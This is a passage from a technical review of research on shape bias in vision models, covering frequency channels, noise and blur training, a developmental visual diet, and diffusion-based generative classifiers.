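*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) directly measured which spatial frequencies people and networks use for recognition. It used critical band masking, a method from hearing research that adds noise in one narrow band of frequencies at a time. If noise in a band makes recognition much harder, the person or network depends on that band.

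They converted 1,100 ImageNet photographs to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 20% of the original, to leave room for the noise. They then added noise at one of four strengths in one of seven bands, each an octave wide (its upper limit is twice its lower limit). The centres of the bands ranged from 1.75 waves across the image, for the coarsest structure, to 112, for the finest detail. Fourteen people, who had unlimited time, and 76 networks sorted the images into the usual 16 categories.

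For each band, Subramanian and colleagues worked out how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. They fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven results and called it the observer's channel. The curve's width shows how broad a range of frequencies the observer depends on, its centre shows where the observer is most sensitive to noise, and its height shows how sensitive the observer is there.

The human channel was 1.00 octave wide and covered about 28 to 56 waves across the image. Earlier studies found similarly narrow channels when people recognised letters or detected striped patterns. All the networks had wider channels, from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise too coarse or too fine to affect human recognition therefore still disrupted the networks.

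Networks with narrower channels tended to have a higher shape bias. Width alone explained 29% of the variation in shape bias, and width, centre and height together explained 51%. People fit the pattern, since they have both the narrowest channel and the strongest shape bias. (The paper defines shape bias as the share of all cue-conflict images that an observer classifies by shape, which is not the usual score, and gives people a value of 0.99.)

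These results support a link between frequency and shape bias, but they don't support equating shape with low frequency. The human channel lies in the middle of the range, at waves of 4 to 8 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. By the calculation above, at 28 waves across the image (8 pixels each), the photograph is stronger than the noise in only about 5% of the images in the diffusion recipe, or 15% if the network averages the colour channels. Training on such images should push a network towards frequencies below those that people depend on most.

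Adversarial training is another problem for a causal reading. Subramanian and colleagues compared copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, and found that stronger training generally made the channel wider. Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training also raises shape bias on the usual score. It therefore tends to increase both width and shape bias, even though the two were negatively related across all 76 networks.

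The method has limits. The four noise strengths double at each step, so each threshold is coarse. The exact width of a 5.98-octave channel is uncertain because it spans nearly the whole tested range. Networks may also do poorly on low-contrast greyscale images for reasons unrelated to frequency. Sensitivity to noise in a band doesn't necessarily mean that a network uses the image's content in that band. Subramanian and colleagues note that, in people, removing frequencies from an image gives different results from adding noise at those frequencies.

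### Steering networks towards chosen frequencies

A better test of causation is to make networks rely on particular frequencies and see what else changes. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) did this for adversarial robustness, but not for shape bias.

They began with networks trained partly to match human brain activity. The more robust networks relied more on the human channel (rank correlation 0.98) and on frequencies below 3.5 waves across the image (correlation 0.87). These correlations alone don't show that using the right frequencies makes a network robust.

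Shao and colleagues then trained new networks in which 30% or 50% of the training images had useful content only in a chosen frequency band. Outside that band, they kept the strength of every wave but randomly shifted its position, which destroys recognisable structure without blurring the image. The networks came to rely more on the chosen frequencies, but those steered towards the human channel became less robust than ordinary networks, and the loss was greater when 50% of the images were altered. Steering networks towards low frequencies improved robustness slightly at best, even though it changed their frequency use far more than matching brain activity had. Steering them towards both bands again reduced robustness.

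Most of the steered networks also resembled the brain no more closely than ordinary ones did. Shao and colleagues suggest that this kind of training teaches a network which frequencies to use but not what to extract from them. The near-perfect correlation between frequency use and resemblance to the brain disappeared when they changed frequency use directly. The same could happen to the weaker correlations between frequency and shape bias, so those need a similar test.

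### Why low frequency is not the same as shape

Shape and texture overlap in frequency. A sharp outline contains all frequencies, and without the high ones it becomes a soft gradient. At u = 0.5, noise hides fur and scales, but it also hides the thin parts that define some objects' shapes, such as the spokes of a bicycle or the legs of a chair. Other textures are coarse, such as a zebra's stripes or a brick wall. So are several of the textures in the cue-conflict images, including the photograph of many bottles side by side.

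*The Shape of Events* reduced a photograph to its edges and split the result into frequency bands. Most of the energy was in the low and middle bands, up to about 34 waves across a 224-pixel image, and almost none was above 67. Contours therefore survive moderate noise better than the finest textures do, but much of their energy is still above the limit of 9 waves at u = 0.5.

The same work includes a network with a raised shape bias that doesn't behave as the frequency explanation predicts. This ResNet-34 learned partly from the outputs of a network trained on recordings from event cameras, which register only changes in brightness and so emphasise edges. Its shape bias was 37.5%, compared with 21.2% for an ordinary ResNet-34. Noise confined to the highest frequencies lowered its accuracy by 12 points and the ordinary network's by 30. But it did little better than the ordinary network on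 blurred images, sometimes did worse when the blur was strong, and did no better on images with ordinary pixel noise. Blur weakens the edges it seems to rely on, and pixel noise covers the low and middle frequencies that carry them.

A network can also become insensitive to high-frequency noise without getting better at recognising shapes. In the same comparison, an adversarially trained ResNet-34 lost only 1.5 points of accuracy to noise in the highest band, but its accuracy on sketches was 2.4 points lower than the ordinary network's.

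Frequency can therefore explain why noise makes fine texture less useful, but not which features the network uses instead. Coarse shape survives the noise, but so do large patches of colour, the overall brightness of a scene and the layout of its background.

### What a network learns from almost pure noise

The cue that replaces texture is easiest to work out when almost nothing of the image remains. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, derived it mathematically for fully connected networks, which have no sliding filters and connect every unit to every unit in the previous layer.

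They first trained small networks on three datasets of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images, each with ten classes. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST items of clothing, and KMNIST handwritten Japanese characters. They replaced each pixel of the training images by random noise with probability p, kept the correct labels, and tested on clean images. At p = 0.75, where people can hardly recognise the training images, accuracy was about 80% to 90% on MNIST and 70% to 80% on the other two datasets. At p = 0.8 it was still about 70% or more on all three. It did not fall to the 10% expected from guessing until p approached 1.

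The theory explains this for extremely wide networks trained to minimise squared error. Such a network's output for a new image is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend on how similar the images are to one another. All the similarities derive from a simple quantity, the overlap between two images. To calculate it, one multiplies the images' values pixel by pixel and averages the products. (The theory first rescales each clean image so that its pixel values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.)

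Suppose first that the training images are pure noise. On average, they have no overlap with the test image or with one another. They differ only by chance, so nothing in them favors one class over another.

Now let a small share ε = 1 − p of each training image survive. The overlap between a clean test image and a corrupted training image is proportional to ε, while the overlap between two corrupted training images is proportional to ε², because both are corrupted. Since ε is small, ε² is negligible compared with ε, so only the overlaps with the test image matter.

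The training images are still interchangeable in every other respect, so the network gives equal weight to all those in a class. Adding up a test image's overlaps with all the images in a class gives the same ranking as calculating a single overlap with their average. The score for each class is therefore proportional to

overlap of test image with (average image of the class − average of all training images)

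and the network picks the class with the highest score. This is a centroid classifier, a centroid being the average image of a class. The number of layers and the type of unit change only a constant that multiplies all the scores.

Chance similarities between the noise and the test image compete with this signal. For a network trained on N images with d pixels each, in C equally large classes, Tahmassebpur and colleagues derive

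signal-to-noise ratio of the output ∝ (1 − p)² × d × N / C

A network can learn from images that are almost useless individually, because the noise differs from image to image and largely cancels in the average, while the part common to the class remains. If the share of each image that survives the noise halves, the network needs four times as many training images to compensate.

To test the theory, the researchers trained wider networks on 4,000 images from each dataset. At p = 0.97, after two constants were fitted for each dataset, the networks' average outputs matched the centroid formula almost exactly. On MNIST, the signal-to-noise ratio also grew with the number of images and pixels almost exactly as predicted. Below about p = 0.9, the networks began to depart from the formula, which means they had started to learn something more complex than class averages.

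### Whether noise teaches shape

On MNIST, a centroid classifier uses shape in a crude sense. The digits are centred and similar in size, so the average of all the 3s still looks like a blurred 3, while fine patterns that differ from image to image cancel out. But the classifier only compares an image, pixel by pixel, with a fixed average image for each digit, so moving the digit slightly to one side can change the answer.

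Dogs in ImageNet photographs vary in position, size and pose, so their average image would have hardly any recognisable outline. It might still keep typical colours and some difference between the centre and the edges. Tahmassebpur and colleagues stress that the rule's accuracy depends on the dataset, and that it worked on theirs because the class averages differ enough.

The result may also look different in a convolutional network. The researchers expect similar reasoning to apply to other architectures that meet the theory's conditions, but they tested only fully connected networks. A convolutional network responds in much the same way wherever an object appears. If its response to a faint signal were linear, as in the theory, and completely independent of position, the response could depend only on the average value of each colour channel and would contain no information about shape.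 Any sensitivity to shape would have to come from nonlinear responses, which the theory leaves out and which appear when more of the image survives the noise.

Only a minority of images in the diffusion recipe are this heavily corrupted. At p = 0.9, the noise is about ten times as strong as what remains of the image. For the photograph in the table above, that noise level corresponds to u = 0.14, so roughly 14% of training images are at least as noisy. Jaini and colleagues' network also trained on all noise levels together, and the copy that Gavrikov and Keuper tested correctly sorted 67% of clean photographs into 1,000 classes. Comparing pixels with 1,000 average images could hardly do that, so the centroid rule does not explain what this network learned.

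A high shape bias may not reflect an understanding of form. A centroid classifier would rarely give the texture answer on a cue-conflict image, because a fine, irregular texture has almost no overlap with a smooth average image. Even a few correct shape guesses based on the rough layout of light and dark could then produce a high score. A network trained on moderate noise may similarly have learned to use coarse layout without learning much about contours. This would fit the noise-trained ResNet-50's gain on restyled photographs and its loss on sketches.

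## Training on images degraded like an infant's vision

Newborns' vision is blurred, poor in colour and insensitive to faint contrasts, so they see coarse forms without fine texture. Their vision takes years to mature. Some researchers suspect that this helps, because a child who can't see fine detail has to learn from overall form first. Networks, by contrast, usually train on sharp photographs throughout.

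The idea comes from research on children born with cataracts in both eyes. After surgery, some gain normal vision but still struggle to recognise whole faces. The usual explanation is that they missed a critical period for learning faces. In 2018 Vogelsang and colleagues proposed instead that these children skip the blurry phase in which other infants learn to combine information across a whole face.

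### Blur first or blur throughout

Vogelsang and colleagues trained a convolutional network to recognise faces, first on blurred images and then on sharp ones. It recognised faces across a wider range of blur than networks trained only on sharp images, only on blurred images, or in the reverse order. Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, repeated the experiment and added a network trained on a mixture of blurred and sharp images throughout, which did better than the blurred-then-sharp network. The original result therefore shows that a network tested on blurred images benefits from training on them, but not that the blurred images should come first.

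Katzhendler and Weinshall then trained two networks for 500 passes each on a mixture of blurred and sharp images. The network that had first trained for 250 passes on blurred images alone did worse than the other.

Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, found much the same with everyday objects. They trained one AlexNet on images that started strongly blurred and became sharp in steps, with only sharp images in the last 20 of 60 passes. It recognised blurred objects hardly better than an ordinary AlexNet. Another AlexNet, trained with blur on a random half of the images throughout, was about as robust to blur as people are. But the mixture raised shape bias only slightly, and the blur-to-sharp sequence raised it even less.

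Forgetting may explain why starting with blur does so little. Jang and Tong had earlier found that networks trained on increasingly sharp images can recognise blurred objects at first but lose this ability as they learn to use fine detail. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* (2024), they therefore kept blurred images in the training set throughout. They trained eight convolutional networks on greyscale ImageNet photographs. When the blur's standard deviation was set at random to 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels, the networks chose shape in over 60% of the decisions that matched either shape or texture. With weaker blur, modelled on focusing errors in everyday vision, 69% of the images stayed sharp and shape bias rose only a little.

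Blur can thus produce a substantial shape bias if it is strong and lasts throughout training. Yoshihara and colleagues never used a σ above 4 pixels, which may be why they found a smaller effect.

### From months of age to training images

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) returned to the developmental order, but changed the images gradually instead of in a few steps and added two more limits of infant vision. They call the method the developmental visual diet (DVD). *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published the study, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de IA inspirado en el desarrollo infantil* (2026).

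The researchers collected published measurements of visual acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity from birth to age 25, and fitted a curve to each. Each pass through the training set corresponds to an age, and a program degrades the images to match vision at that age. The setting α is the number of months per pass. In the balanced version of the diet, α is 2, so the network reaches age 25 after 150 of its 300 passes and presumably trains on images of adult quality from then on.

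For acuity, the program blurs the image with

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100 × x)

where w is the width of the image in pixels and x is the acuity at that age. A newborn's acuity is about 20/600, which means seeing at 20 feet what an adult with normal vision sees at 600. For an image 224 pixels wide, σ is then about 9 pixels. It falls to 1.5 pixels at an acuity of 20/100 and to a negligible 0.3 at 20/20.

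For contrast, the program splits the image into waves of different spatial frequencies and deletes those whose power is below

threshold = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

Here P is the power of the strongest wave, t is the age in months and C is the contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The setting β determines the threshold at birth, and λ is the age after which the threshold falls faster. The balanced version sets β to 1/10,000. Power is amplitude squared, so at birth the program deletes waves with less than about a hundredth of the strongest wave's amplitude.

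Like pixel noise, the contrast threshold removes mostly fine detail. But unlike blur, it spares strong fine patterns and deletes faint coarse ones.

For colour, the program mixes the photograph with a greyscale copy:

image = S × colour version + (1 − S) × greyscale version

where S rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood. All tests use sharp, full-colour images, whatever age the network has reached.

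### Shape bias and clean accuracy

Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of α, β and λ on 280,000 photographs and found a trade-off between shape bias and accuracy. They picked three combinations and used them unchanged to train ResNet-50s on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories.

| Training on ecoset | Months per pass | Shape bias | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
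| Ordinary | – | 34% | 63.0% |
| Diet favouring accuracy (DVD-P) | 4 | 70% | 65.0% |
| Balanced diet (DVD-B) | 2 | 83% | 58.7% |
| Diet favouring shape (DVD-S) | 1 | 90% | not stated in the text |

DVD-P is unusual among the methods that strongly raise shape bias because it also improved clean accuracy. The comparison is fairly strict because all the networks, including the ordinary one, were trained without very small crops and with some blur, greyscale and brightness changes. Similar choices raised shape bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, which may be one reason the ordinary network has a shape bias of 34% rather than the usual 21%.

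The adults in the comparison scored about 96% and the children aged four to six 88%. DVD-S scored higher than every other network Lu and colleagues tested. They claim "the strongest reported reliance on shape information to date", but overlook Jaini and colleagues' image generators, one of which scored 99%. The scores also aren't strictly comparable with most others, because Lu and colleagues calculate the shape bias separately for each of the 16 categories and report the median, so a few categories with a strong texture bias hardly affect the result.

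The three combinations were chosen partly for their scores on the same cue-conflict images used in the final test. This probably didn't inflate the results much, since the diet also raised shape bias without further tuning on other training sets, including ImageNet, and in eight other architectures, two of them vision transformers. It also raised shape bias in networks that learned without labels. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition.

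The balanced network had a strong shape bias by a simulated age of about 20 months. Lu and colleagues compare this with children, who show a shape bias by about age two. The agreement depends on the choice of α. The network reached 20 months after ten passes at two months per pass, but ten passes would be ten months in DVD-S and 40 months in DVD-P.

### Shapes hidden in scenes

A network could score higher on cue-conflict images just by ignoring texture. Lu and colleagues therefore also used IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which the parts of a scene, such as a forest or a market, together form the shape of an object, such as a bird or a teapot. They counted how often a network identified the hidden shape and how often the scene.

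An ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.7% of the pictures, and a ResNet-50 trained on restyled photographs did so in 14.3%. DVD-S, here trained on ImageNet, reached 36.2%. It named the scene in 20.1% of the pictures, compared with about 60% for other models. DVD-S still missed most of the shapes, but its result is better evidence of shape recognition than the cue-conflict score alone, because a network can't find the hidden bird just by ignoring the trees.

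The gain appeared mostly with the stronger versions of the diet. DVD-P identified the shape in 16.4% of pictures, about as often as CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images.

DVD-S also beat the general-purpose multimodal models GPT-4o (15.2%), Gemini 2.0 Flash (21.2%) and Llama 4 Scout (12.5%). Lu and colleagues write that they explicitly prompted these models to look for the shape. But in the instruction quoted in their methods, they only ask for one of ImageNet's 1,000 class names and don't mention a hidden shape. A model that answered with the scene was following that instruction, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether it could have found the shape. Newer models have since replaced all three.

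### Degraded images and adversarial attacks

The balanced network recognised blurred objects and faces about as well as people did at each level of blur. Lu and colleagues also tested 16 other degradations. When the degradation was strong, the network was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one on images with noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on images with quality problems such as missing pixels. The results for blur are the least surprising, since the diet includes blurred images. Jang and Tong's training on strong blur also helped with noise, but not with weather or reduced contrast.

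Accuracy also rose sharply under adversarial attack, from 11% to 39% when a multi-step attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.001. With the same limit, Jang and Tong's strong-blur training raised accuracy only from 13.6% to 19.6%, though on different images and architectures. The attack is weak. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limit is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

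Adversarial training still gave good protection against such attacks. The diet did better against random noise, which Lu and colleagues also count as an attack, and on most other degradations. Adversarial training took 4.6 times as long.

### What contrast contributes

To find out which part of the diet matters, Lu and colleagues trained the balanced version with every combination of the three degradations. There are seven combinations, plus ordinary training. The paper gives figures for these:

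| Degradations in training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Acuity | 41% |
| Acuity and colour | 44% |
| Contrast | 73% |
| Acuity, contrast and colour | 85% |

Contrast alone accounts for 39 of the 51 points gained. The paper's methods section describes contrast alone as matching the full diet, but it falls 12 points short. The size of that gap is uncertain because only one network was trained per condition. The difference between contrast and acuity is much larger and unlikely to be due to chance.

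Lu and colleagues explain the result by the strength of an image's low-frequency waves, which form its coarse patterns. In their account, strong waves carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones add little more than uniform texture. Blur keeps both, but the contrast threshold keeps only the strong ones. In their example images, objects are recognisable from the strong low-frequency waves, while the weak ones show only shapeless patterns.

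Another possible reason is that the network trains for much longer with poor contrast than with strong blur. Children approach adult acuity within a few years, and each pass represents two months, so the first three years take only 18 of the 300 passes. Lu and colleagues point out that contrast sensitivity matures more slowly. They also tuned β and λ, which affect only contrast, while the acuity curve had no separate setting for its strength.

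The results for noise fit this explanation. Training with the acuity curve alone hardly improved the network's performance on noisy images, whereas Jang and Tong's networks, which were trained with blur throughout, became far more robust to every kind of pixel noise. Blur may therefore be more useful than the seven-way experiment suggests. A fairer comparison would apply blur and contrast loss for equally long and remove equal amounts of image power.

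The exact form of the contrast loss seems to matter less. Lu and colleagues got similar shape biases when they replaced the sharp cut-off with a gradual one, weakened waves without deleting them, or used separate developmental curves for different spatial frequencies.

### Whether the order matters

The earlier blur experiments suggest that a network that finishes training on sharp images should forget much of what it learned from degraded ones. To test whether order matters, Lu and colleagues trained networks with the same acuity, contrast and colour values in random order. The networks trained in developmental order made more shape choices and fewer texture choices than these did. Averaged over three training runs, their shape bias stayed higher from a simulated age of 20 months onward.

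Lu and colleagues conclude that developmental order is better than random augmentation, but their control may not test this well. The diet assigns one age to each pass, so the shuffled version presumably alternates between whole passes at very different ages. Two other studies, one by Katzhendler and Weinshall and one by Yoshihara and colleagues, instead mixed blurred and sharp images within each pass, and this worked better than starting with blur. A network trained on such a mixture has to handle both kinds of image throughout training, and might do better than the shuffled network.

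It is also unclear why the diet's effect lasts when the effect of early blur mostly didn't. The slow recovery of contrast probably helps. The learning rate was a tenth of the rate Jang and Tong used, so later training may have changed the early features less. Shape bias may also survive training on sharp images better than the ability to recognise blurred objects does.

Other groups have tried similar schedules. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) proposes blurring images only in the first 40 of 200 passes. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025), Cai, Lin and colleagues trained networks without labels on videos of objects, adding colour and sharpness in five stages. They also trained the networks to give neighbouring frames similar features. The networks recognised objects more robustly, even though the schedule left out contrast,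 the most important factor in Lu and colleagues' experiment. In a second method, Cai and colleagues used this schedule for the first 30% of training and standard image alterations afterwards. These networks outperformed ones trained in the standard way, but the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of starting with poor vision, because the second method also matched neighbouring frames throughout.

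## Shape bias in large pretrained models

Some of the models with the strongest recorded shape bias were not trained to have it. Image generators used as classifiers score highest, followed by a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. Many models that learn from images and text together also favour shape. All of these models differ from an ordinary ResNet-50 in several ways, including size, training data and objective, so it is hard to tell what causes the bias.

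### How an image generator classifies

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description. Jaini and colleagues used three such models as classifiers without training them any further. By Bayes' rule,

probability of label given image ∝ probability of image given label × probability of label

They treated all labels as equally probable in advance, so the best label is the one under which the image is most probable. A classifier that chooses labels this way is called a generative classifier. A discriminative classifier, such as an ordinary ResNet-50, computes the probability of each label directly from the image.

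Diffusion models can't calculate the probability of an image exactly, but their success in restoring a noisy copy of it gives an estimate. For a cat with elephant skin, the procedure is:

1. A program draws a noise level t between 0 and 1 and adds that much noise to the image.
2. The model restores the noisy image given the description "A bad photo of a cat". It then restores the same noisy image given the elephant description, and so on for every category.
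3. The program measures how far each restored image is from the original.
4. It repeats this with fresh noise, averages the distances for each label and picks the label with the smallest average.

As a formula:

chosen label = the y with the smallest average of w(t) × ‖x − x̃(x_t, y, t)‖²

x is the original image, x_t is its noisy copy, and x̃ is the model's restoration of that copy under label y. The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of squared differences. The weight w(t) is exp(−7t), so about half of the weight falls on the least noisy tenth of the range.

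Jaini and colleagues noticed that the restored images usually lacked the texture of the original, which suggests how shape could determine the label. If the elephant skin is missing from every restoration, its absence adds about the same amount to every label's distance and has little effect on which label is closest. The outline can still make "cat" the closest label, because a restoration as a cat fits it better than a restoration as an elephant does.

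A small distance doesn't always mean that a model has recognised the object. Muse, a generator that fills in masked parts of an image, had close to chance accuracy even on undistorted photographs. For a picture of a bottle with a bear's fur, Muse's output was closest to the original when the label was "airplane". Muse apparently couldn't turn the picture into a realistic airplane and returned something close to the input instead.

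The method is also slow, since the model has to restore the image at least once for every label. Jaini and colleagues say it doesn't yield a practical classifier.

### The scores

Two of the three generators, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models. Imagen adds and removes noise in the image's pixels, while Stable Diffusion does so in a compressed version of the image. The third, Parti, is autoregressive: it converts an image into a sequence of tokens and predicts each token from the description and the tokens before it. Multiplying the tokens' predicted probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence, so Parti needs only one pass per label and no added noise.

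| Model | Shape bias | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B, the 22-billion-parameter transformer | 87% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, one description per label | 80% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 descriptions per label | 57% | 0.28 |
| ViT-L, a smaller transformer trained on 14 million images | 42% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 0.21 |

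The shape bias of all three generators falls within the range for individual people, 92% to 99%. Of the models compared, Imagen makes errors most like people's, though people's errors are much more similar to one another.

Imagen may lead the other two generators partly because it was tested on small images, which lack fine texture. But Jaini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion at 512 by 512 pixels and Parti at 256 by 256, so low resolution can't explain why both score above 90%.

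The researchers also tested the models on ambiguous images, including a drawing that people can see as either a duck facing left or a rabbit facing right. When asked for each animal in turn, Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Muse restored it in the position and pose in which people see it. (Muse replaced Parti, which can't edit images directly.) This suggests that these models can use an outline without help from texture, but the researchers tried only four images and did not score the results.

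### How much noise explains

Jaini and colleagues conclude that diffusion-style training is "indeed a crucial factor" in the shape bias of these models. Their main evidence is the ResNet-50 they trained on noised images, which had a much stronger shape bias than the ordinary network. They acknowledge that generative training, the quality and quantity of the data, and the language component may also contribute. Later in the paper, they list the importance of diffusion training among the open questions.

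Parti is the main problem for this conclusion. Its shape bias is only one point below Stable Diffusion's, yet it neither trains on noised images nor uses noise to classify. A model can therefore have a shape bias above 90% without noise. Noise also wasn't enough to bring the ResNet-50 to that level, since its shape bias reached 57% on unaltered test images.

Stable Diffusion doesn't fit the frequency explanation neatly either. The explanation assumes that noise is added to pixels, but Stable Diffusion adds it to a compressed version of the image, where fine detail doesn't necessarily disappear first. Of the three generators, only Imagen clearly meets the explanation's conditions.

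All three image generators learned from huge numbers of captioned images and classify by scoring how well a label accounts for the whole image. Jaini and colleagues also tested two captioning models called CapPa, which generate text from images. Both had a higher shape bias than most discriminative models but a lower one than the image generators. Training on captioned images may therefore account for part of the generators' shape bias, and learning to generate images for another part. A cleaner test would be to train a diffusion model, an autoregressive model and an ordinary classifier on the same labelled images and compare their shape bias.

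### Whether generative classifiers avoid shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training set but fails elsewhere. Texture or the background of a photograph can be a shortcut. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, point out that the earlier shape-bias results could come from extra training data, or from a resistance to distorted images that only diffusion models have. They therefore trained all their generative and discriminative classifiers from scratch on the same data.

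They used diffusion models for four image benchmarks and an autoregressive language model for one set of online comments. For Camelyon, the table gives accuracy on images from a new hospital. For the others, it gives accuracy on the group of examples where the classifier does worst, usually because the shortcut suggests the wrong label. The middle column gives the best result from three methods designed to counter shortcuts.

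| Benchmark | Possible shortcut | Ordinary training | Best countermeasure | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (type of bird) | Land or water in the background | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | The person's gender | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue samples) | How a hospital prepares its slides | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Region and year | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
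| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mentions of a demographic group | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on all five, though its lead on CelebA is negligible. On CivilComments, the gain came with lower accuracy on ordinary test data, 79.8% against 90.6%. The diffusion models had far more parameters than the ResNet-50s they were compared with, but on Waterbirds larger ResNets did no better than small ones.

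Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the difference in training objectives. Once a discriminative classifier labels most training examples correctly from the background, its error is nearly zero, so further training teaches it little about the bird. A generative classifier is trained to model the whole image, so it keeps learning about the bird as well. Measurements on the comments fit this explanation. The training signal from examples that the model could already classify using the shortcut soon vanished in the discriminative model but not in the generative one.

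To test whether generative training simply produces better features, they also trained a language model to predict the text of a comment and then its label. Its accuracy on the worst group was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for a model that predicted only the label and 61.4% for the generative classifier. In this case, generative training helped only when the model learned to generate the text from the label and classified with the resulting probabilities.

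A small mathematical example shows when the approach should work. The label y is +1 or −1. A core feature equals y plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. A shortcut feature equals B × y in 90% of cases and −B × y in the rest, and many further features are pure noise. Li and colleagues compared logistic regression, which is discriminative, with linear discriminant analysis, which is generative and gives the features the weights

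w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average features of the two classes and Σ describes how the features vary within a class. For independent features, the weight is the difference between the averages divided by the variance.

With unlimited data, the core feature therefore has a weight of 2/σ², or about 89 at σ = 0.15. The shortcut's averages differ by 1.6B and its variance is 0.36B², so its weight is 4.4/B and it adds or subtracts 4.4 regardless of B. The core feature therefore has about 20 times as much influence at σ = 0.15. At σ = 0.6, the core feature's weight falls to 5.6 and the two features have almost equal influence.

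The experiments followed the same pattern. At σ = 0.15, the generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after 16 examples, while logistic regression kept relying on it until trained on thousands. At σ = 0.6, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues conclude that there is "no free lunch" because generative classifiers tend to rely on features that vary little within a class, which helps only if those are the right features.

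This preference may not favour shape. A dog's outline changes with its pose and the camera's position, while its fur looks much the same in every photograph. By this reasoning, a generative classifier could favour fur. The five benchmarks support the claim that generative classifiers can avoid some shortcuts, but they don't explain the 99% because none of them sets shape against texture.

Newer results also limit the claim about shortcuts. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) found that diffusion classifiers lost far more accuracy than OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on a benchmark that changes image backgrounds. The diffusion classifiers were also more susceptible to shortcuts based on the size and order of objects, but less likely to attach an attribute to the wrong object.

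The two sets of results don't necessarily contradict each other. Li and colleagues trained a generator for each task, while the 2026 study repurposed models that already generated images from text. The background also contributes heavily to a distance summed over the whole image, and whether it causes errors depends on how much backgrounds varied in training. The cue-conflict images contain no scene around the object, so a model can score 99% on them and still depend heavily on backgrounds in real photographs.

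### Whether size causes shape bias

Before the image generators, ViT-22B had the highest recorded shape bias. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, trained this transformer on about four billion images and then fine-tuned copies of it on ImageNet at three resolutions. The paper describes the ViT-22B models' shape bias as the highest ever recorded in vision models. The copy that takes images 384 pixels wide has a shape bias of 87%. The paper plots the scores of the 224-pixel and 560-pixel copies but doesn't give the numbers.

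In online discussion of the result, one reader asked whether size causes the shape bias or only accompanies it. Researchers who build larger models also change the training and architecture, and may do so with this benchmark in mind. Another reader replied that people had predicted the effect long before anyone tested it, and added that a network that large would probably overfit ImageNet, which is one reason larger networks usually come with larger datasets.

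The published comparisons don't separate the effect of model size on shape bias from the effect of training data. ViT-22B has far more parameters than the ViT-L that scored 42%, but it was also trained on nearly 300 times as many images. Comparing ViT-22B with ViT-e, a smaller transformer with four billion parameters trained on the same data, would isolate the effect of size. Dehghani and colleagues make this comparison for depth estimation and video, but not for shape bias.

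A model doesn't have to be large to have a strong shape bias, and a larger model doesn't always have a stronger one. The three image generators score higher than ViT-22B, although they are smaller and learned from less data. Among CLIP-like models, *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports a shape bias of 65.6% for a model with five billion parameters and 58.3% for its successor with eight billion, even though the successor's answers matched either the shape or the texture slightly more often.

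ViT-22B also differs from humans in some respects. The error consistency of its three fine-tuned copies ranges from 0.20 at 224 pixels, slightly below ResNet-50's, to 0.28 at 560 pixels, so it depends a good deal on fine-tuning. Dehghani and colleagues also tested whether images that look alike to people have similar features in the network. A version fine-tuned on 64-pixel images scored 64.9, lower than every other model compared and barely above the 62.3 of the same network before any training.

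### CLIP and the role of captions

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained together on 400 million captioned images so that an image and its caption get similar features. To classify an image, CLIP compares its features with those of a short description of each label and picks the label whose description is closest, so people can give it new labels without retraining it.

Studies disagree on how much CLIP's measured shape bias depends on the wording of the label descriptions. Jaini and colleagues measured 57% when they averaged 80 descriptions per label and 80% with the single description "A bad photo of a" followed by the label. Gavrikov and colleagues found almost no effect of wording, with their CLIP model scoring 61% with the 80 descriptions and 60% with either "a photo of" plus the label or the label alone.

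The disagreement may come from the word "bad" or from different versions of CLIP, since Jaini and colleagues name a large version in their text and a smaller one in their tables. They also tested the image generators with only the "bad photo" description. If wording can change CLIP's score by 23 points, the generators' scores need to be checked with other descriptions.

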